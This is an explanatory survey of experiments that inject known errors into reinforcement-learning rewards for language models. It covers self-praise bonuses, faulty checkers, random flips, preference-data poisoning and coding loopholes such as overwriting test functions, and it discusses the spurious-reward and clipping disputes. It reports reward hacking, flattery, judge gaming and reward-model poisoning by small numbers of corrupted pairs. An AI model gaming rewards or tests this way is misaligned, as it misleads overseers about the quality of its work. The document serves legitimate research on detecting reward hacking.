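# Controlled experiments on reward misspecification: comparing error types, intensities and random seeds fairly

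## What these experiments compare and where they came from

In reinforcement learning, a rule called the reward scores an AI model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward is misspecified when its scores depart from what the designers want. In a controlled experiment on misspecification, researchers deliberately build a known fault into a reward, train a model on it, and compare the result with a model trained without the fault.

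In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one language model on the same prompts for the same number of steps. A second language model acted as a judge and scored each answer for quality. One copy trained on the judge's score alone, and the other trained on that score plus a bonus for any answer containing self-praise. If only the second copy ends up praising its own answers to users, the bonus is the likely cause, since the experimenters changed nothing else.

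### Faulty rewards and what policies do with them

The starting model is the model before this training begins. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. The training reward is the number the policy is trained on, which here is the judge's score plus the bonus. Much of the literature calls it the proxy reward. The clean score is the judge's score without the bonus. In the biased runs, the experimenters log the clean score but do not train on it alone. The injected error is the bonus, and its trigger is self-praise.

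*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it does not rank responses as the designers' true preferences would. Reward hacking occurs when training makes the policy more likely to produce responses that score high but are worse by those preferences. The self-praise bonus makes the reward misspecified before training begins, and the experiment tests whether the policy learns to hack it.

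A toy example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between the two. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. It is misspecified because it gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen, yet no cleaning plan that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. Now suppose the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two clean. Skalse and colleagues call this reward and the owner's true reward a hackable pair. They also proved that if policies may choose actions at random, every pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Nearly any fault could therefore do harm in principle,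 but we cannot use this kind of theory to predict which faults a policy will exploit in a given training run.

Some reward errors help training. According to the analysis in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), scoring mediocre responses too low can steer the policy away from them and speed up its progress on the true reward. The effect depends on the combination of reward, starting model and learning algorithm.

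### One training step

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each step the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt (DeepSeek used 64 per question). The reward gives each response i a score r_i. The algorithm then measures each response against its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / SD

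Here the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards, and A_i is the group advantage. An update to the model's weights then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how much a single update can exploit the difference.

Suppose four responses have clean scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the update pushes the policy away from the last response. If that response contains a line of self-praise that earns a bonus of 0.5, its training reward becomes 0.9, the highest in the group. Its advantage rises to about +1.35, so the update now pushes the policy towards the worst response. The best response's advantage falls to +0.58, and those of the two middle responses fall to −0.96, although the text of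 all three is unchanged.

By the same arithmetic, the bonus has no effect if all four responses praise themselves or if none does, because the differences within the group stay as they were and so do the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which the responses hardly differ in score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. One later proposal drops the division, so two laboratories could inject the same bonus, both say they used GRPO, and apply different pressure.

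The KL penalty limits these changes. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the starting model. The penalty multiplies this divergence by a weight β and subtracts the result from the quantity that training maximises. DeepSeek set β at 0.04 and kept the penalty outside the reward, so it does not enter the group advantage. With a large β, the policy behaves much as it did before training, including how often it praises itself.

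### Arms, seeds and confounds

An arm is all the runs that share one reward condition. The self-praise comparison has two arms, but experiments often need more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) sets out four arms that share the same data, steps, seed and hardware and differ only in their active reward terms. One arm uses random rewards. In earlier work on the same family of models, training with random rewards had produced most of the usual gain, so the researchers committed in advance to withdraw any result that the random arm matched.

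Each run also depends on random choices, such as the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples. The training seed is the number that fixes these choices. Giving both arms the same seed equalises little beyond the start, because the two policies sample different responses after the first update that differs. A gap between two single runs can therefore come from the reward or from chance.

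A confound is anything besides the reward that differs between the arms and could produce the same change in behaviour. If the biased copy had trained for longer, or on prompts that invite boasting, nobody could tell whether the bonus caused the change.

### Why faults found in practice are hard to learn from

Commercial training runs are full of confounds. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several changes in that update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes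 that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but it is impossible to tell from that release how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The measurements didn't help either, because the offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

A stranger case shows how hard it is to tell when a fault began. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025 but says it may have started earlier. Mentions also rose, by nearly the same proportion, in samples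 without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI sensibly removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but because the repair combined two changes, it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

Wang, Hao and colleagues find the same three obstacles wherever a language model acts as judge: the true quality of a response is usually unobservable, the judge has many entangled biases, and researchers do not know when exploitation began. Injecting an error avoids these obstacles because experimenters know which error they added, can log the clean score beside the training reward, and can date the onset, meaning the training step at which exploitation passes a threshold set in advance.

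The clean score excludes only the injected error, though, and still comes from a judge with its own biases. The convenient setup also makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model write access to the environment that evaluated its work, so that it could corrupt the evaluator. The paper presents this access as a way to make hacking observable and does not claim that production coding systems usually grant it.

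### The early systematic study

The method predates its use on language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained much smaller agents in four simulated environments: highway traffic with a few self-driving cars, social-distancing policy in a pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each environment. They then constructed nine faulty ones, trained agents on those, and scored the agents on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues knew of no earlier peer-reviewed work that focused specifically on reward hacking.

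The faults fall into three classes. A misweighting includes the right terms but gets their relative importance wrong, as when a traffic reward puts too little weight on acceleration, and therefore on carbon emissions. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A scope error measures over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

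| Environment | Fault in the reward | Class | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty on health cost | Misweighting | No | No |
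| Pandemic | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the agent. They changed the size of its neural network by two to four orders of magnitude, and as checks they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell abruptly, at a threshold where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. In the clearest example, cars merged onto a highway under a reward for average speed. Small networks learned to merge in a way that slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp, so the more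 numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

A faulty reward that correlated with the true reward gave little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 rollouts per agent and found it positive in most cases, often strongly so, including cases where hacking occurred.

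One of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, as did three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. These counts don't show which class is most dangerous, because the faults were tested in different environments and had no common measure of strength. A mild misweighting may have been compared with a severe ontological error. The results also depend on what the experimenters varied. Larger networks did not lower the true reward under the Riverraid misweighting, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for more steps on a reward that penalized jerky movement too little, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

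These experiments compare stronger agents with weaker ones under the same faulty reward, which suits a question about capability. A suitable control for measuring the effect of the faulty reward itself would be agents of the same sizes trained on the true reward.

### The move to language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the distinction between faulty and true reward to language models. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on those labels. As they optimised a policy against one of these trained models, the gold score rose and later fell. The KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training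 settings. Policy size made little difference: the gap between the trained model's score and the gold score was almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found results closer to the thresholds of Pan and colleagues. They trained models to write programs against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and counted a hack when a program scored high on those tests but close to zero on the complete set. With the same faulty reward and training budget, the final hack rate was 0.08 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 at 7 billion and 0.65 at 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose to 0.86 on the incomplete tests, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

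The two studies may disagree about size because they involved different kinds of fault. Exploiting a loophole in a test suite takes some programming skill, while exploiting the scattered mistakes of a learned reward model may not. But the studies also used different tasks, algorithms and measures of exploitation, and Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so we can't tell from the published results whether the kind of fault explains the disagreement. A fair test would need both kinds of fault in one set-up. Its designers would have to choose which errors to inject, how strong to make each one, what control to train beside them, and how many runs to give each arm.

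## Putting a known error into the reward

Experimenters can put an error into the score itself, the checker that produces the score, a reward model's training data, or the policy's environment. This choice determines whether they can still see the clean score during training and whether the policy can learn to cause the error.

| Route | What the experimenter does | What it imitates | Is the clean score observable? | Can the policy learn to cause the error? |
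|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Adds α to the clean score when the trigger appears | A judge's taste for a style | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty checking rule | Accepts wrong responses, or rejects right ones, that contain the trigger | Blind spots in answer checkers, tests and judges | Yes, if an exact checker exists | Yes, and it can learn to avoid false rejects |
| Random flips | Reverses each verdict with probability p | Mistakes without a pattern | Yes | No |
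| Corrupted preference data | Adds pairs that favour a feature to a reward model's training data | Biased annotators or biased data | Only through a substitute | Yes |
| Loophole | Leaves a weaker check that also earns full reward | Mistakes in the design of coding tasks | Yes, through the full tests | Yes, if it finds the loophole |

### Errors in the score and the checker

A bonus is the easiest error to build. The training reward is

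r = r_clean + α·b

where b is 1 if the response contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. In the self-praise experiment, Wang and colleagues set α at 0.5 and used a second judge to decide b. The bonus imitates the tastes of real language-model judges, many of which favour long or flattering answers. Since the policy earns it whatever the quality of the response, it has a reason to add the trigger even to answers that are already good.

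A faulty checking rule suits tasks with right and wrong answers, where the clean reward is 1 or 0. A false-accept rule gives 1 to any response that is correct or contains the trigger. Adding the trigger to a correct answer gains nothing, so the policy benefits from it only on prompts it sometimes gets wrong. A false-reject rule gives 0 to a correct response that contains the trigger, and the policy can regain the lost reward by dropping the trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of rule on arithmetic problems, where an exact checker can supply the clean score throughout training.

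Real checkers both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected error rates from a survey of 58 studies. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, one rule-based checker had a false-reject rate of 10.4% and accepted no wrong answers. A language model used as a checker had a false-accept rate of 33.6% and a false-reject rate of 16.2%. Some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. A rule that rejects some correct answers therefore reasonably imitates a program that matches answers against a key, and a rule that accepts some wrong answers reasonably imitates a lenient judge or a set of tests that covers too little.

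With random flips, the experimenter reverses each verdict with probability p. If the clean reward is r, the expected training reward is

p + (1 − 2p)·r

When rewards are flipped with probability p = 0.2, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The policy cannot learn to cause the error, because nothing in a response changes its chance of being flipped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the results of unit tests on short Python programs, singly or in correlated blocks, and scored the trained models with the unflipped tests. They redrew the flips each time a prompt was repeated, and they note that this does not model a checker with persistent blind spots. For example, a checker that fails to recognise 0.5 as 1/2 will do so at every step.

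### Errors learned from preference data

A reward model is a network that learns to score responses by training on pairs in which somebody has marked one response as better. Training raises σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Each pair records which response was preferred but not why, so any feature that the preferred responses share can raise the score.

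Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few corrupted pairs it takes to bias a reward model toward a format. They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several scored responses each, and kept 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. For the baseline, they deleted every sample containing the format under study, either bold text or lists. To make corrupted pairs, they took responses that used the format, removed it from a copy of each, and marked the original as preferred. They then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the baseline data plus a small number of these pairs.

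Their test used 200 pairs per format, and the two versions in each pair again differed only in format. An unbiased reward model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Corrupted pairs added | Preferred the version with bold | Preferred the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

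About 500 pairs (0.7% of 71,600) were enough to produce a strong preference for either format. For lists, 100 pairs produced most of the effect. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the first increase for bold, from 57.5% to 61.0%, could be chance. As the number of corrupted pairs grew, the preference for lists rose sharply at first and then levelled off, while the preference for bold rose late. The percentage of corrupted data is therefore a poor common unit for the strength of an error.

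Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates a policy on pairs of its own responses, here the ones the reward model scored best and worst. A single DPO pass over 60,000 prompts made the policy use more bold text and more lists. The researchers also split the same prompts into three rounds and let the updated policy write new responses for each. The first 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as the whole single pass, and later rounds added more. Training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses fresh samples, left the policy with more bias than the single pass.

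In their single-pass experiment, the policy trained on the baseline reward model used more bold and more lists than the starting model, even though that reward model was trained without corrupted pairs. Using the starting model as the control for a biased policy would therefore overstate the effect of the injected error.

A learned reward also has no separate uncorrupted part to log, so researchers need a substitute, such as an outside judge, a second reward model trained without the corrupted pairs, or a fixed gold model like the one Gao, Schulman and Hilton used.

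In the format study, only format can explain a corrupted label. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a case in which annotators judge quality honestly but the reward model still learns a bias. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to respond to prompts containing the phrase "can you" with a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a poor answer that did not mention it the rest of the time. In testing, 42.4% of the model's responses to prompts with the phrase mentioned AI, compared with 11.8% of its responses to prompts without it.

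This model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Hahm and colleagues paired the top response with the bottom one. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. With human labellers following the same protocol, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's pairs and tested it on 1,000 new prompts, each with two similar answers, only one of which contained the keyword. The reward model scored that answer higher in 76.9% of cases. Training the policy with PPO (on two seeds) or DPO raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 0.194 to 1.00.

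That rise overstates the effect of the faulty reward alone, because Hahm and colleagues had also taught the policy to put the keyword into its better answers. To separate the two causes, they ran further arms, several of which used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They used four outside reward models, all of which scored text without the keyword higher when the content was similar. Even so, the keyword appeared in more of the selected responses as N grew, because the responses containing it were better answers. In a policy whose keyword answers were only slightly better, increasing N from 1 to 16 raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. The rate did not rise when both kinds of answer were equally good.

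The most informative arm applied the corrupted reward to two clean models in which keyword and quality were unrelated. At the checkpoint with the best quality score, PPO had raised the keyword rate from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These are different, smaller models, so we can't subtract one result from the other. Still, the reward alone seems to account for much less than the headline figure suggests.

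Hahm and colleagues also mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, the bias grew under best-of-N sampling to about the level produced by the original tampered dataset, but it did not grow at 3%. Zhang and colleagues needed less than 1% biased data, perhaps because a pair that differs only in format gives the reward model nothing else to learn. The two thresholds are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues measured preferences between matched texts, while Hahm and colleagues measured the content of a policy's selected responses. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link between quality and bias.

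### Loopholes in the environment

A loophole moves the error from the score into the task. *SimHack* (2026) uses LeetCode programming problems and the reward

r = 0.5·[compiles] + 3·[passes the true tests or passes the loophole check]

where each bracket is worth 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An honest solution and a successful exploit both earn 3.5. In one version the policy can overwrite the testing function. In the other, the prompt asks for the shortest code that passes the examples shown, and the loophole check runs only those examples. A separate record of whether the code passes the true tests lets the researchers label every sample as a hack, as correct, or as neither.

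Formally this is a false-accept rule, but the trigger is now code that the policy has to discover how to write. Designers know which flaw they left in, but they may not foresee every way to exploit it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) addresses this by wrapping the environment in a layer that mediates every action and flags any exploit on a predefined list. An earlier environment of the same kind flagged any attempt to read a hidden file containing the solution. The flags are exact for listed exploits, but the layer would miss any exploit the designers did not think of.

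### Checking that the reward carries the error

In experimental psychology, a manipulation check tests whether a treatment delivered what the experimenters intended. Here it tests whether the reward contains the stated error at the stated rate. For a bonus or a checking rule, researchers can score a few hundred rollouts with and without the error and see whether the differences follow the rule. For a learned reward, the matched pairs of Zhang and colleagues and of Hahm and colleagues serve the same purpose.

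The detector that looks for the trigger makes mistakes of its own, and researchers can measure them by labelling a sample of responses by hand. Suppose it fires on a share h of the responses that contain the trigger and on a share f of those that do not. Producing the trigger then raises the expected reward by

α·(h − f)

With α = 0.5, h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the bonus is worth 0.425. The detector's mistakes also distort the logged rate of self-praise. If 1% of responses contain self-praise, the detector will flag nearly 6%, mostly false alarms.

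False alarms do more damage when they are systematic. If a judge meant to detect self-praise also flags a confident tone, the policy can earn the bonus by sounding confident, and the experiment then tests a different error from the intended one. Matching an exact string avoids that problem but may count harmless uses of the string. In the tampering study, the two clean models mentioned AI in 10.0% and 11.0% of their answers before any training on the corrupted reward, and the metric counted all of those answers as biased.

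The source of the clean score also needs checking. Hahm and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4.1, on pairs that differed mainly in the keyword and found that it chose the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. They conclude that the judge has no keyword bias, although a neutral judge would choose that version near 50% of the time. This preference is in the opposite direction to the effect they report, so it cannot explain that effect, but it could easily distort a study that relied on small differences in judged quality.

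The parts of the reward that the error leaves unchanged also affect what the policy learns. Plesner and colleagues subtract 0.25 from any response that lacks a proper code block, and their flips don't change this penalty. At p = 0.5 the test results carry no information on average, but the policy still receives a usable signal about format, so treating that arm as pure noise would lead a reader to misinterpret what the policy learned.

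Error rates can change as the policy changes, so measuring them once before training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false-accept and false-reject rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a checker, used without reference answers, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

### Wrong labels that were right

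Experiments with wrong answer keys show the value of such checks most clearly. Whenever a problem with a wrong entry in the key comes up, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. Shao and colleagues (2025) built a key from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems. A model trained on this supposedly 100% wrong key came within 5% of the MATH-500 accuracy of a model trained on correct answers. This and similar results suggested that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct labels.

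Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the comparison program failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

The researchers cleaned the set of wrong labels in stages. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong label with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that the checker had not matched. The researchers then inspected 100 random cases by hand, added any errors they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process. GPT-5 Pro's mistakes do little harm, because listing a false answer as valid may remove a wrong label from the set but doesn't add a correct one.

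The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. A final hand check of 100 cases found no errors, which puts the remaining error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. The first sample is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 16.4% figure. If 16.4% of the labels were right, a random sample of 20 would include 8 or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Either that sample was unusual by chance or the filter missed some correct labels, though the final check found none.

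Zhu and Kang then retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model trained on verified wrong labels scored 9.0 points below the one trained on clean labels on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points below it on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The earlier gains therefore seem to have come from learning the answer format, helped by a good number of correct labels. But none of the four arms (clean labels, wrong labels, random answers and format only) used the uncleaned key, so the increase in the gap from 5 to 9 points could partly reflect other differences between the two studies.

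The pattern of the wrong labels mattered as well as their rate. During training, the policy received 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already made often and could easily repeat. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, which is also almost entirely wrong, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Both arms have an error rate close to 100%, so a manipulation check should also report how the errors are distributed.

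Their paper also rejects the claim, based on random flips, that this kind of training tolerates heavy noise. It argues that real checkers are mostly deterministic, so random flips are the wrong model of them. This limits what flip experiments can tell us about practice, but it does not make their measurements wrong. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two literatures by arguing that policies cope with many random flips but are harmed by wrong labels that follow the policies' own errors.

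### The dispute over realism

The best argument for injecting errors is that experimenters can define in advance what counts as exploitation. When a policy exploits an unplanned fault, someone has to decide afterwards which responses were hacks. Language-model judges often do this, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* points out that they can fail. With a planted error, a program can identify the hacks instead. Experimenters can also set the strength of an error they built, which they cannot do with a fault they haven't found.

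However, an experimenter who chooses the trigger has already decided which exploit the policy will find, which is the hardest thing to predict in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that was trained against a language-model judge and collapsed on 5 of 10 seeds, mostly into empty responses. Few people would have thought to inject a reward for empty responses. Natural faults can also be milder than planted ones. In another case from the survey, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems moved by only 0.20. The policy never learned to exploit the leaks for more reward. An experimenter who imitated those tests with an easily learned keyword would probably have predicted a much worse outcome.

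Realistic settings can make experiments harder for others to check. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in its production training, which outsiders cannot rerun. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed it up at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code, data and models so others can check the work, but it does not describe a production system.

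Intermediate designs give up some of each advantage. The testbed in *From Rebound to Remedy* makes hacking possible without prompting it, so the experimenters know the fault but the policy has to find the exploit. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, and kept the real tests to measure its mistakes. The best validation score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, with one seed per verifier. These mistakes are realistic, but the two verifiers differ in both the rate and the pattern of their errors, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the gap.

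I think injecting errors is the better way to compare error types or intensities, because the experimenter needs to be able to set how strong each error is. Estimating how often ordinary training goes wrong requires studying errors that arise on their own.

Zhu and Kang also study the effect of naturally occurring errors by correcting them and training on both versions of the data. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. One author corrected each faulty item and a second verified the correction. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original version gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected one. This comparison isolates the effect of errors that human annotators really made. But the method requires people who can recognise every error, and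 it cannot make a fault stronger than it already was.

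## Holding the starting model, prompts and sampling fixed

To isolate the effect of a known reward error, experimenters need arms that differ only in that error, because almost any other training setting can become a confound.

| Condition | How a difference between arms could imitate a reward effect |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the saved version of the model) | One arm starts from a version that already shows the behaviour or learns it more easily |
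| Prompt set and order | One arm's prompts invite the behaviour or cover a subject the model knows better |
| Template (the fixed text around each prompt) | A poor template lowers one arm's starting score, and training then wins back the loss |
| Temperature (the amount of chance in choosing words) | At a higher temperature, rare behaviour appears more often and training can reinforce it |
| Group size | A larger group is more likely to contain the trigger |
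| Length cap | A lower cap cuts off more answers, which then count as wrong |
| Optimiser and clipping (the rules that set and limit each update) | Larger updates change behaviour more in the same number of steps |
| KL weight β | A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model |
| Judge or checker, including its version | A stricter version lowers one arm's scores although its answers are no worse |

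Some of these effects are as large as those experimenters hope to measure. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt that raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on the same correct answers, written in other ways. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

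Group size affects how many groups a bonus can influence. If the starting model produces the trigger in 1% of its responses, about 8% of groups of 8 will contain it, compared with about 47% of groups of 64.

The same length cap can affect the arms differently. If the injected error favours long answers, the biased policy will reach the cap more often, and its clean score will fall because its answers are unfinished. Researchers can detect this by logging the share of unfinished answers in each arm.

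Filters cause a similar difficulty. Some training methods discard any group whose responses all earned the same reward, because the policy learns nothing from it. Under a correct reward, this removes the problems that the policy always or never solves. Under a coin-flip reward, 16 responses earn the same reward only about once in 33,000 groups, so nearly every problem stays. The two arms then train on different problems although their settings are identical. Experimenters can switch the filter off, or use the starting model to choose the problems once, before training.

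Response length and distance from the starting model may also diverge between runs during training, but those differences result from the reward. Forcing the runs to match on either measure would remove part of the effect under study.

### Choosing the hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that experimenters choose before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each update), β and the clipping limit. Tuning means trying several values and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a team tries five learning rates on the clean reward, then trains the biased arm once, at the winning rate. The clean arm gets five chances at a high clean score and the biased arm gets one, so the search produces part of the gap between their scores.

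Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on random flips in which the settings may have affected the results. The experiment used a KL penalty and no clipping, and the flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short extra test, restoring clipping raised the noisy arm's accuracy by about 6 points.

Tuning each arm separately changes the settings along with the reward. The result can also depend on which score the team tunes by. Choosing the biased arm's learning rate by its training reward favours the run that exploits the error most, while choosing it by the clean score favours the run that exploits it least, so the same reward could appear harmful or harmless.

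It is fairer to take the settings from earlier work, or from a pilot on separate prompts, and use them in every arm. The team then repeats all the arms at two other learning rates and reports every result. If the biased arm shows more of the behaviour at all three rates, learning-rate tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. The repeats triple the computing time, so a team with little available may have to limit them to the main comparison.

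### The spurious-reward dispute

A comparison with matched settings can still mislead if it uses only one starting model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on math problems and changed the reward between arms. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the answer key | 29.1 |
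| Majority vote | It matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

For this model, training with correct rewards gained only 7.7 points more than training with random rewards. But when Shao and colleagues trained eight more models in the same way, random rewards brought little or no gain in the Llama and OLMo2 families, and some models got worse. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only under the correct reward.

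The arms were not perfectly matched. The incorrect arm, whose answer key Zhu and Kang later re-examined, used only problems whose majority answer was marked wrong, and these were presumably harder than the rest. The random arm doesn't have this flaw, but its result is the hardest to explain, because a coin flip is as likely to give a response a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average.

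Shao and colleagues suggested that training had strengthened the model's useful habit of writing Python code in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65.0% of its answers on MATH-500 contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Under the random reward, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%.

They tested the idea by changing the coding habit directly. Making the untrained model begin every answer by proposing to use Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, its gain disappeared, but the incorrect reward restricted in the same way still raised accuracy on MATH-500. The coding habit therefore seems to explain only some of the gains, and it does not explain how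 random rewards could strengthen a habit.

### Clipping

One proposed answer is clipping, which limits how far a single round of updates can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). GRPO divides the token's new probability by its old one. When this ratio is above 1 + ε, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still lowers the probability. When the ratio is below 1 − ε, only a positive advantage has an effect, and it raises the probability.

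*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why clipping could favour tokens that the starting model already produces often. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before the upper limit applied. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the token never receives the extra downward push from clipping. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become likelier, even when the rewards are random.

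Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways. None of these runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps, although further runs without clipping improved or got worse depending on the random seed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result with the same model. They used Shao and colleagues' hyperparameters but took the prompt from their own training software. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

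Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs because it ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part averages out to roughly zero over many steps, while even a small correction adds up if it always points the same way.

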